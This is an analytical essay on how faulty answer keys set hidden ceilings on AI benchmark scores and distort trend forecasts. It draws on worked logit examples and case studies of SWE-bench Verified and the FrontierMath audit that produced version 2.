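Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 known mislabelled items, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection. Results on a mislabelled item often have little to do with ability, so its estimated discrimination is low. The formula squares discrimination, so the software rarely picks such items.

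That protection could fail for the strongest systems. Hofmann and colleagues' item curves have no upper limit, and Land and Bikel point out that with such curves, a faulty key has to show up in the item's estimated discrimination or difficulty. If the fault makes an item look extremely difficult, the software will give it only to the most able systems. Hofmann and colleagues also note that all items that none of the original models solved get effectively the same maximum difficulty, and that a better model will quickly be given those items. They recommend regularly updating the difficulty estimates with results from newer models. But unsolved items also tend to have more faulty keys, so someone would need to check those keys as well.

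## What a wrong ceiling does to a fitted curve

A wrong ceiling distorts high scores much more than low ones, so it changes the shape of a trend as well as its level. Steady progress can then appear to slow down or speed up.

### False slowdown

Suppose that the ability of the best system rises by exactly one logit per period, from −2 to 3. One item in ten has a wrong answer key that no system matches, so the true ceiling is 90%. The frontier scores over the six periods are about 11, 24, 45, 66, 79 and 86%. A forecaster who converts those scores back into ability gets different results depending on the assumed ceiling:

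| Period | Observed score | Ability if ceiling is 100% | Ability if ceiling is 90% (true) | Ability if ceiling is 87% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7% | −2.12 | −2.00 | −1.96 |
| 2 | 24.2% | −1.14 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 45.0% | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 79.3% | 1.34 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 85.7% | 1.79 | 3.00 | 4.21 |

With an assumed ceiling of 100%, the first step is 0.98 logits and the last is 0.45, so progress appears to slow by more than half even though the true rate is constant.

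The size of the distortion depends on the score s, the true ceiling c and the assumed ceiling, which can be called A:

apparent gain in ability / true gain = A(c − s)/(c(A − s))

When the assumed ceiling A is 100% and the true ceiling c is 90%, the forecaster infers 91% of the true gain at a score of 45%, 56% at a score of 80%, and 32% at a score of 86%.

The same mistake makes forecasts of future scores too high, even though it leads the forecaster to underestimate how fast systems are improving. The best straight line through the six abilities in the 100% column rises by 0.80 logits per period. Extending it gives scores of 94% and 97% for the next two periods, but the actual scores will be 88% and 89%. After two such misses, the forecaster would naturally conclude that progress has slowed even further.

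### False acceleration

A ceiling that is too low has the opposite effect, making steady progress look like acceleration. With an assumed ceiling of 87%, the steps in the table grow from 1.01 logits to 1.89. In the seventh period the score reaches 88.4%, above the assumed ceiling, and the formula for ability is undefined.

The forecaster then has to raise the ceiling, but raising it just enough to fit the new score still overstates the most recent steps. With a ceiling of 89%, the latest step comes out as 1.69 logits and the one before it as 1.17, when both were 1.

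Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, up from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% two months earlier. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview*, one commenter described a way to convert these scores into a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a system completes half the time. By this method, the estimated horizon rose from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. Another commenter calculated that this would mean a doubling every 24 days, compared with recent estimates of about four months.

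The first commenter had never published the method because scores on the benchmark seemed certain to level off well below 100%, and without knowing where, the horizons "could really be anything". For example, the jump from 80.8% to 93.9% is 1.3 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 2.7 logits if it is 95%. If the ceiling is 90%, the jump can't be calculated, because 93.9% is above it. Another commenter also warned about memorised solutions and suggested using SWE-Bench Pro instead. That commenter guessed that the new model could do tasks of 2.5 to 4 hours with 80% reliability, compared with 11 hours from the first commenter's method.

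### Trends in raw percentage points

As on the invented test, raw scores make steady progress look uneven even when the forecaster knows the ceiling. In the constructed series, the gains are 13, 21, 21, 13 and 6 percentage points, so progress appears to speed up and then slow down.

Growth rates are just as misleading. The score more than doubles in the first step and rises by only 8% in the last. But a system that scores 20% is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this to temperature in degrees Celsius, where 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1.

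SWE-bench Verified shows how much the choice of scale and ceiling can matter in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the best score was 75%, well below the 85% that the forecast AI 2027 had expected by the end of that month. The best score had been about 64% when AI 2027 came out in April. According to OpenAI, the best score then rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026. The monthly rate of progress in the two periods can be calculated in several ways:

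| Measure of progress | Gain per month, April to August 2025 | Gain per month, August 2025 to February 2026 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage points | 2.7 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Logits, ceiling 100% | 0.13 | 0.06 | 55% |
| Logits, ceiling 90% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Logits, ceiling 83.6% | 0.24 | 0.21 | 14% |

The lowest ceiling comes from OpenAI's audit, and 90% is the bottom of Brand and Denain's range. Progress either fell by more than half or hardly changed, depending on which row is right. If the ceiling was 83.6%, no system could have reached the 85% forecast in AI 2027 without learning the answers, so missing it was not evidence of slow progress.

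The figures are rough because each rate is based on only two scores, and the first is approximate. The lowest ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the later 93.9%.

Some evaluators measure a ceiling directly and divide by it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, checked whether the maintainers of software projects would accept AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers accepted 68% of the original human-written fixes, so METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) divides the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68. A system whose fixes are accepted as often as the human ones then scores 100%.

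An error in that baseline changes every normalised score by the same proportion. If maintainers would really accept 75% of the human fixes, all the scores and their yearly gain would be about 10% too high. This distortion is much milder than the one in logits, which grows towards the ceiling. Still, METR calls its results on the rate of improvement "shakier" than its other findings and regards them as only suggestive evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated tests.

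### Corrections partway through a series

Fixing a benchmark can distort a trend if the older scores are not corrected. Suppose someone repairs all the faulty items in the constructed series after the fourth period. The ceiling rises to 100%, and the last two scores become 88.1% and 95.3% instead of 79.3% and 85.7%. A forecaster who treats the six scores as one series and assumes a ceiling of 100% throughout gets steps of 0.98, 0.94, 0.86, 1.35 and 1.00 logits. Progress seems to slow, then surge in the period of the repair, then return to about its initial pace.

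The surge looks even bigger if the repaired items are also easier than the others, as they were for some models on Humanity's Last Exam. To avoid the surge, evaluators have to retest the older systems on the corrected version, or at least recompute their scores from saved answers.

Changes to the test set-up have the same effect. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits for its runs of SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models, and its graph now shows only results from the new version by default. This keeps the jump out of the trend but leaves a shorter history.

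The set of tasks can change too. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a much smaller effect because AI systems have solved 11 of them elsewhere. For GPT-5 mini, which scores about 60%, the difference was 0.1 points. A three-point difference would matter a great deal near the ceiling, where it is almost half of the last period's gain in the constructed series.

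### Why early scores can't reveal the limit

A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can estimate it by fitting the curve's upper limit, or asymptote, to the data instead of fixing it in advance. This works badly when the scores are still low.

In the constructed series, a forecaster who has seen only the first three scores could try limits of 70%, 90% and 100%, choosing the best growth rate and midpoint for each:

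| Assumed limit | Fitted score, period 1 | Fitted score, period 2 | Fitted score, period 3 | Forecast for period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10.5% | 25.0% | 44.6% | 69% |
| 90% (true) | 10.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% | 86% |
| 100% | 10.8% | 24.0% | 45.1% | 94% |

All three curves pass within one point of every score. On a test of 200 items, the sampling error of those scores is 2 to 3.5 points, so all three curves are consistent with the data. Yet their forecasts for the sixth period differ by up to 25 points.

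*Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) points out that early data contain almost no information about a logistic curve's maximum, because growth far below the maximum is nearly exponential. Data from further up the curve help only gradually. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), measurements from the early and middle parts of a population's growth curve still gave an "extremely wide confidence region" for its final size.

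Sandberg describes a more extreme case, a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their limit. Curves with limits of 1, 2 and 5 are then identical up to a height of one half, so no number of perfect measurements below that height could distinguish them. Fitting an ordinary logistic curve to such data would give a definite limit, but only because the forecaster had assumed that growth slows as it does in a logistic curve.

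Even when that assumption is right, noise makes the estimated limit unreliable. Sandberg simulated a logistic curve with a limit of 1 and took five noisy measurements from before its midpoint. The estimated limit averaged 0.88 over 500 repetitions. When the growth rate was known in advance, the average was closer, at 1.04. A forecaster has only one series, and an estimate from one series is much less certain than an average of 500.

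Sandberg also notes that early estimates of the limit tend towards twice the current level, and recommends treating them as lower bounds in most cases. For the constructed series, doubling the current score gives an estimated limit of 48% after two periods and 90% after three. The second estimate is right only because the series has then reached its midpoint, where a logistic curve is at half its limit. Benchmarks are an easier case than epidemics, another common use of S-curves, because nobody can score above 100%.

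### After the curve bends

Scores reveal far more about the ceiling once they have passed the midpoint and started to level off, but they show where it is only if ability is still rising at the same rate as before.

Two explanations produce exactly the same six scores in the constructed series. In one, the ceiling is 90% and ability rises by one logit per period. In the other, every item is sound, the ceiling is 100%, and ability follows the 100% column of the first table, with steps that shrink from 0.98 logits to 0.45. No statistical test on those scores could distinguish the two. More periods wouldn't help, because suitably shrinking steps would also reproduce the later scores.

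Comparing results for individual items across runs can help distinguish the two explanations. On a 200-item version of the test, the latest system fails about 29 items under either explanation. If the ceiling is 90%, 20 of those items are faulty and the system will fail them on every run, while the other nine or so are sound items it failed by chance. If all the items are sound and equally hard, every failure is due to chance, and only about four of the 29 will recur on a second run.

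Items in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty, and a system may fail the hardest ones every time even though they are sound. A forecaster can check whether stronger systems solve an item more often than weaker ones. If they do, the item is probably sound. An item that no system has solved may be faulty or still too hard.

Some benchmarks have the data for such checks. Stanford's AIMS lab has published the results of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also fits a Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, to these results, and the model predicts held-out results well. Good predictions don't show that the tasks are sound, because the model treats an impossible task as a very difficult one.

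Reading the failed items is often the quickest way to tell which explanation is right. If the ceiling in the example is 90%, about seven in ten of the latest system's failures are on faulty items, whereas if it is 100%, none are. An auditor who carefully checked ten failures would therefore have a good idea of the answer.

A second benchmark of the same ability can also help distinguish a ceiling from a real slowdown. A slowdown affects every test from the same date, while a ceiling flattens scores only on its own test. If systems stuck at 86% on one test keep gaining a logit per period on a harder one, where they score about 50%, scores on the first have probably reached its ceiling. The comparison is weaker if the harder test measures a somewhat different skill or if developers have started training systems specifically for it.

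### Fitted limits and later scores

Some of the limits that Krakauer fitted to frontier scores up to December 2025 can now be compared with newer scores.

Krakauer's limit of 94% for MMLU is close to the ceiling suggested by the audit of that benchmark, but the agreement may be a coincidence. He chose between curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), on which lower values are better. The logistic curve scored 25.9 and a straight line 27.0. By the usual conversion, the logistic curve is only about 1.7 times as well supported as the line, which is hardly enough to show that the rise in scores had slowed at all.

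On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve scored 16.7 and the straight line 29.6 (lower is better), which makes the curve about 600 times as well supported. But the curve's upper limit of 92% soon proved too low. On the list Vals AI published in September 2026, 17 models score above 92%, and the best scores are now about 95 to 96%.

So data can provide strong evidence that a curve has bent without showing clearly where it will end. A Gompertz curve fit the GPQA data practically as well as the logistic one, with an AIC of 16.8. The fitted limit was also very close to the best scores of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the latest models in Krakauer's data, scored 91.67% in Vals AI's runs.

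*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) got a similar result from much flatter curves. It tracks scores on six benchmarks as its procedure draws more samples, and estimates a limit for each. When the researchers required each limit to be at least as high as the best score seen, five of the six limits equalled that score. On the sixth benchmark, LiveBench, two reasonable types of curve gave limits 5.5 points apart. A fitted limit may therefore add little information beyond the highest score so far.

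Krakauer reasonably interprets the impossible limit of 104% for HumanEval as a sign that scores had not yet saturated, but all three types of curve fit the ten data points about equally well. Capping the limit at 100% would avoid an impossible result, but the limit would then come from the cap, and the data would still provide no estimate of the share of faulty items.

A commenter on LessWrong tried to estimate the share of unsolvable tasks in SWE-bench by fitting S-curves with free upper limits to four rankings. All four curves levelled off below 80%, which would mean that more than 20% of the tasks were impossible. The commenter thought that was clearly too many and concluded that progress was probably slowing down, which had made the fitted limits too low.

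The limits were indeed too low as forecasts of the best scores, which reached 80.9% by February 2026 and 93.9% in April. Better scaffolds may explain some of the difference, since the later scores may not have come from the same set-ups as those in the rankings. But the explanation that the commenter rejected was more plausible than it seemed, because OpenAI's audit later implied that at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty.

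Both findings can be true if newer systems pass many of the faulty tasks. The level that scores approach can then rise over the series as more of the answer key leaks into training data. A curve with one fixed limit can't represent that rise, and even a perfectly fitted asymptote may be well above the ceiling for a system that has never seen the key.

The commenter also suggested a way to detect a slowdown. If systems improve steadily and the difficulties of the tasks are spread symmetrically around the middle, scores should rise along a symmetric S-curve. The first half of the curve then predicts the second, and a shortfall in the second half suggests progress has slowed. But faulty items would cause the same shortfall on a single benchmark. The commenter expected the signal from one benchmark to be weak and proposed combining several, which would also help distinguish faulty items from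 a real slowdown.

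## FrontierMath, a ceiling misjudged and then corrected

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, could have levelled off for either reason. In October 2025 Epoch AI allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, but an audit finished in June 2026 found faults in about 40%.

### The benchmark and its first error estimates

Six leading models had each solved less than 2% of FrontierMath when Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it. More than 60 mathematicians helped to create the problems, which usually take a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a system has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. The floor is therefore close to zero, and a system is unlikely to match an error in the answer key by luck.

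The original version of FrontierMath had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate level to exploratory research. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, ten problems from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4 are public, and the reported scores use the other 290 and 48.

Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem, but second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI later gave 7% as its estimate at release, counting fatal ambiguities in the question and mistakes in the answer key or grading script. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but it used 10% as a cautious figure. If no system can match a faulty answer key, an error rate of 5 to 10% limits the highest possible score to between 90 and 95%.

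### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The best single run on Tiers 1–3 at that time scored 29%. To find out how many more problems were within reach, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times and counted how many it solved at least once:

| Number of runs | Solved at least once | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
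| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Some earlier research suggested that each doubling of attempts adds about the same amount to the share of problems solved, in which case enough attempts would eventually solve everything. On FrontierMath the gains shrank, and Epoch AI guessed that the total would level off below 50%. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no system had solved, and every attempt failed.

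That test can't rule out a very small chance of success. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 attempts would probably all fail. The test also can't distinguish a problem that is too hard from one with a wrong answer key, since GPT-5 would fail both every time.

Other systems had solved some problems that GPT-5 had not. Epoch AI pooled 127 runs of various models, including the 32 above, and found that together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 such problems.

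Epoch AI then estimated how far the 57% would rise with unlimited further runs. It added about 1 point for GPT-5, 6 points for ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, another 6 for all the other models, which gave a limit of 70%. It attributed 10 points of the remaining 30 to faulty problems, which left 20%, or 58 problems, that were apparently sound but that the models could not solve.

The 10% fault rate was the weakest part of this calculation because it relied on earlier reviews, while the number of solved problems came from a direct count.

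### The audit of 2026

Epoch AI found two more faulty problems in Tier 4 in January 2026. The grader for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The statement of the other was wrong, and when Epoch AI corrected it and retested the stronger models, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem. The test has 48 problems, so each is worth 2.1 percentage points, and two of the models gained more than four points from these repairs.

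OpenAI later noticed more errors in the benchmark than expected while testing its models, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then began an independent audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems and mathematicians to check them. On 11 May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid.

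Version 2 came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of problems that the audit changed, from which the fault shares follow:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fault share | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". The final share is higher than the one-third reported in May, so the later work must have found more errors than it ruled out.

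The first reviewers found errors in only one problem in 20, probably because a small slip is easy to miss when reading someone else's solution, and an independent solution can take an expert days. By 2026, models could attempt every problem many times, and repeated answers that disagreed with the key showed the mathematicians which problems to recheck. But if a model's wrong answer persuaded a reviewer to change a correct key, version 2 would slightly favour models that make the same mistake.

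### The October estimate reconsidered

With a fault share of 43% instead of 10%, Epoch AI's subtraction for Tiers 1–3 gives an impossible result of −13% (100% − 70% − 43%). Either the 70% limit was too high, or systems could match the answer key on many faulty problems, so that some problems count toward both the 70% and the 43%.

Systems had solved 57% of the problems by October 2025, and the audit left 57% of Tiers 1–3 unchanged. These could be quite different sets of problems, because a system can still score on a faulty problem, as many did on GSM8K. The matching percentages therefore don't show that systems had solved every sound problem.

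The numbers do put a useful constraint on the answer. Depending on how many of the ten public problems were faulty, between 162 and 172 of the 290 private ones were sound. Suppose the number was 165, the same as the number of solved problems. Then for every faulty problem that some system solved, one sound problem must have remained unsolved:

| Faulty problems solved | Sound problems solved | Sound problems not yet solved |
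|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165 | 0 |
| 20 | 145 | 20 (7% of the test) |
| 58 | 107 | 58 (20% of the test) |

If 20% of the problems had been sound but too hard for AI systems, the systems would have had to match the answer key on 58 of the 125 faulty problems. That seems unlikely, because Epoch AI calls the errors critical and the test's answers are almost impossible to guess. The true share of sound problems beyond the systems' ability was probably well below 20%, though not necessarily zero. Comparing the list of solved problems with the list of corrected ones would show what it was.

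The audit also suggests a simpler explanation for why GPT-5's results flattened. Most or all of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed on 100 more attempts could have had wrong answer keys.

### The same systems on both versions

If systems never match a faulty key, and the repaired problems are as hard as the others, a score on version 2 should equal the old score divided by the sound share. For Tier 4 the sound share is 62%. (For the 48 private problems alone it is between 60% and 65%, depending on whether the two public problems were faulty.)

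Two systems allow a rough test of this rule. One is Google's AI co-mathematician, which runs several lines of investigation in parallel and reviews its own work. *AI co-mathematician (2026)* reports that it solved 23 of the 48 private problems in version 1. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, and the developers could not see them. The other system is GPT-5 Pro. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved six of the 48 in a run on Epoch AI's usual scaffold.

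| System | Tier 4, version 1 | Prediction for version 2 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% | 19.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | 77% | 75.6% |

The predictions are this accurate partly by luck. On the 41 private problems of version 2, the standard error is about 6 points for GPT-5 Pro and 7 for the co-mathematician, so a prediction ten points off would also have been compatible with the results. The rule also doesn't require a system to solve exactly the same sound problems again.

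The new scores also come second-hand. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the GPT-5 Pro score, copied from Epoch AI's data file. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives the co-mathematician's score, taken from the LM Council leaderboard.

The runs may not have used exactly the same settings. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025, after GPT-5 Pro's first run. GPT-5 Pro also gained another correct answer in the January regrading. Adding that answer to the original six would raise the prediction to 24%, still within one standard error. Digital Applied says that the co-mathematician's first run had none of the compute limits applied to other models.

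The rule may predict slightly too high a score on Tiers 1–3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on version 1, and dividing by the sound share of 57% predicts 91% on version 2. But Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 first on version 2 with 87%. If GPT-5.5 Pro would also get 87% of the sound problems right, it must have matched the key on about 6% of the faulty ones to reach 52.4%, so a small q is enough to explain the difference. The difference could also arise because the repaired problems are harder than the rest.

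Correcting the ceiling also changes the estimate of how much of Tier 4 AI systems had solved before the audit. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that systems had solved 20 of the 48 private problems at least once when GPT-5.4 came out. The co-mathematician later solved 23, including three that no earlier system had solved. Adding the two it failed but others had solved brings the total to 25, or 52%. But only 29 to 31 of the 48 problems were sound. If none of the 25 was faulty, systems had already solved more than 80% of the sound problems, though they seemed to have solved only about half.

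### Why the rankings held

Epoch AI reports that all scores rose on version 2 while the rankings stayed similar. The formula s = (1−ε)p + εq explains both results if q is close to zero for every system. Faulty problems then multiply each system's accuracy on the sound problems by the same number, 0.62 on Tier 4, which makes the scores too low and the gaps between them too small but preserves their order. With only 41 problems, chance can still change the order of systems whose scores are close.

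The order would have changed more if some systems had learned the faulty answer keys. This was possible because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to much of it. In version 1, OpenAI had the questions and answers for 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results give little sign of memorised answers.

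The faulty problems left the rankings correct but distorted the trend. On version 1 of Tier 4, the record rose from 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro to 48% for the co-mathematician. That is a gain of 0.4 logits if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, but 0.8 logits if it is 62%. A forecaster who overlooked the faulty problems would therefore have measured only about half of the progress.

Combining scores from the two versions leads to the opposite mistake, overstating progress. The co-mathematician held the version 1 record of 48% in May 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 in June. A chart with both scores would show a 40-point gain in about a month, but most of it came from correcting the benchmark. The co-mathematician's score on version 2 is 76%, so the gain on the same test was about 12 points.

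### The 70% projection and the corrected ceiling

A 2025 Epoch AI report on what AI might look like in 2030 projected that systems would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The October study found this believable, since systems had already solved 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once and might only need to become more reliable.

Whether the projection came true depends on the version. In OpenAI's comparison from April 2026, the highest score on version 1 was GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4%, about 18 points below the projection. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on 12 June, more than two weeks before the half-year ended.

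The projection extended scores from version 1 and, judged strictly on that version, it failed. But the failure is weak evidence about the pace of progress. If no system could match a faulty answer key, the ceiling of version 1 was about 57%, so a score of 70% was impossible. A system that could solve 70% of the sound problems would have scored only about 40% on version 1. GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored 50%, so systems had probably passed the projected level of ability before GPT-5.5 came out.

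By September 2026, the best systems could solve almost every Tier 4 problem. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, and henry reports 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no earlier AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. LLM Reference lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol from a run later that month.

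Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for these scores. The audit removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 that Epoch AI originally held back from OpenAI must remain. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 that OpenAI could not access, provided Epoch AI has kept them private. Claude Opus 5.5, whose developer lacks OpenAI's access to the other problems, scored 95% according to LLM Reference.

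A system that reasons correctly is very unlikely to match a wrong answer key, so few errors can remain in Tier 4, and Epoch AI lists no further corrections after June. The ceiling of the corrected version is therefore close to 100%, and systems can reach it. On version 1, a system as capable as Astra would have scored only about 60%, and readers could easily have mistaken the missing 40% for mathematics that AI could not yet do.

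## Forecasting when the ceiling is uncertain

Forecasters often have to extend a trend before anyone has audited the benchmark thoroughly, as Epoch AI did when it projected 70% on FrontierMath. They can set the ceiling at 100%, take a value from an audit, estimate the ceiling as part of fitting the curve, or average forecasts that assume different ceilings. They can also leave out scores that may be close to the ceiling, or switch to a corrected or harder test.

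### Three scores and three ceilings

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and the frontier score was 30% at month 0, 45% at month 6 and 60% at month 12. To forecast month 24, a forecaster converts the first and last scores into logits for an assumed ceiling c, using ln(s/(c−s)), and extends the average slope for another 12 months:

| Assumed ceiling | Ability, month 0 | Ability, month 12 | Ability forecast, month 24 | Score forecast, month 24 | When the score reaches 75% |
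|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.85 | 0.41 | 1.66 | 84% | 7 months after the last score |
| 85% | −0.61 | 0.88 | 2.36 | 78% | 9 months after the last score |
| 70% | −0.29 | 1.79 | 3.87 | 69% | never |

Assuming a lower ceiling makes past progress look faster but still lowers the forecast, because the score has less room to rise.

The three scores provide little evidence for one ceiling over another. For each ceiling, the best-fitting logistic curve passes within 1.3 points of every score, which is less than the sampling error of about 2 points on 500 items. The scores are only 1.4 times as likely under a ceiling of 85% or 100% as under one of 70%. Even that ratio probably overstates the evidence against 70%, because real frontier scores also depart from their trend for reasons other than sampling error, such as a better scaffold.

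### What each procedure assumes

Forecasters usually assume a ceiling of 100%, which requires no information about the items. Epoch AI uses this ceiling in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fits an S-curve to the best scores over time. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in the answer key could make a perfect score impossible, but expects little effect on the fit because most of the scores are below any such ceiling.

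That may be true of the fit, but the forecast can still be wrong. In the example, forecasts that assume ceilings of 85% and 100% differ by 6 points after a year and eventually by 15. Assuming a ceiling of 100% does little harm while the forecast stays in the middle of the range, but much more as it nears the top.

A forecaster who takes a ceiling from an audit assumes that the audit is accurate and that future systems won't match the faulty answer keys more often than expected. Both assumptions can fail, as they did for SWE-bench Verified, where two audits gave ceilings of 83.6% and 90 to 95%, and a system later scored 93.9%.

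A logistic curve with a floor of zero and a free ceiling has three unknowns, so it can pass exactly through all three scores. The fitted curve levels off at 90% and gives a forecast of 80% for month 24. Changing the middle score from 45% to 44%, a difference of five items, would raise the fitted ceiling to 116%, and changing it to 46% would lower the ceiling to 79%.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* sensibly accepts a fitted limit only if the curve is almost flat over the last fifth of the data, and otherwise would report it only as a lower bound. The example fails that test because the score is still rising by 15 points every six months. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling when they measure saturation, but this doesn't work in a forecast because it rules out any further rise.

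Leaving out the last score and fitting only the middling ones makes the estimated pace depend less on the ceiling. Between months 0 and 6, estimated ability rises by 0.65 logits if the ceiling is 100% and by 0.88 if it is 70%. Between months 6 and 12, it rises by 0.61 and 1.20 logits respectively. But the forecaster still needs a ceiling to convert forecast ability back into a score. Forecasts for month 24 from the first two scores alone range from 67% to 85%, which is slightly wider than before.

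The remaining option is to switch to a corrected or harder test. Some systems must have taken both tests, or the forecaster can't tell how much of a change in scores comes from the switch. If the new test is harder, the forecaster also has to assume that both measure the same ability. Ho and colleagues make this assumption when they place many benchmarks on one scale, though they acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. The new test's ceiling is also unknown, and very hard tests tend to contain faulty items.

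### Averaging over several ceilings

A forecaster who can't choose between the three ceilings can give each one a weight and average the forecasts. With equal weights, the average for month 24 is 77%. If the weights are adjusted for how well each curve fits the scores, the ceilings of 100% and 85% get 37% each and the ceiling of 70% gets 26%. This raises the average by less than one percentage point.

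Arrival dates can't be averaged in this way, because the score never reaches 75% if the ceiling is 70%. A more useful forecast, with equal weights, is that the score has a two-in-three chance of reaching 75% by month 24. That figure covers only the uncertainty about the ceiling. A complete forecast would also allow for a change in the pace of progress.

### What a random sample of items adds

These weights are guesses until someone checks the items. Suppose reviewers examine 50 randomly chosen items and find 8 faulty. They would estimate that 16% of all items are faulty, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 29%. If no system can match a faulty answer key, the ceiling is probably between 71% and 92%, and the forecast for month 24 is between 69% and 81%.

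That range is still wide, but this small audit gives much more information about the ceiling than the scores do. If 15% of the benchmark's items are faulty, finding 8 faulty items in 50 is about 14 times as likely as it would be if 30% were faulty. The audit also rules out a ceiling of 100%, as long as at least one of the eight faults lowers systems' scores.

The forecaster can replace the three ceilings with a probability distribution. If every fault share seemed equally likely before the audit, the share now follows a beta distribution with a mean of 17%. Averaging the forecasts over this distribution gives a score of 76% for month 24, almost the same as before. The distribution also gives a 92% chance that the ceiling is above 75%, and a 72% chance that it is high enough for the score to reach 75% by month 24 at the past pace.

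A larger sample would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't settle what counts as a fault, which was probably the main disagreement between the two audits of SWE-bench Verified. It also wouldn't show how often future systems will match the faulty keys. If they match half of them, a fault share of 16% gives a ceiling of 92% instead of 84%. The auditors can check how often current systems matched the key on the eight faulty items they found, but that is too few for a good estimate.

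### Why a sample of failed items is different

Many auditors check only items that a good system failed. Suppose that 80 of the 500 items (16%) are faulty and that no system matches their keys. At month 12 the best system fails 200 items, including all 80 faulty ones, so a random sample of 50 failures would contain about 20 faulty items (40%). Anyone who treated those 50 as a random sample of the whole benchmark would put the ceiling at 60%, which is the system's current score, and forecast no further progress.

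The share of failures due to faulty items also rises as systems improve, even if the benchmark stays the same. It is 23% at month 0, 29% at month 6 and 40% at month 12.

Treating the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited as a random sample of SWE-bench Verified would give a ceiling of 41%, about half the best score at the time. To avoid this mistake, an auditor has to multiply by the share of items that the system failed:

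ceiling = 1 − (share of items failed) × (share of those failures that are on faulty items)

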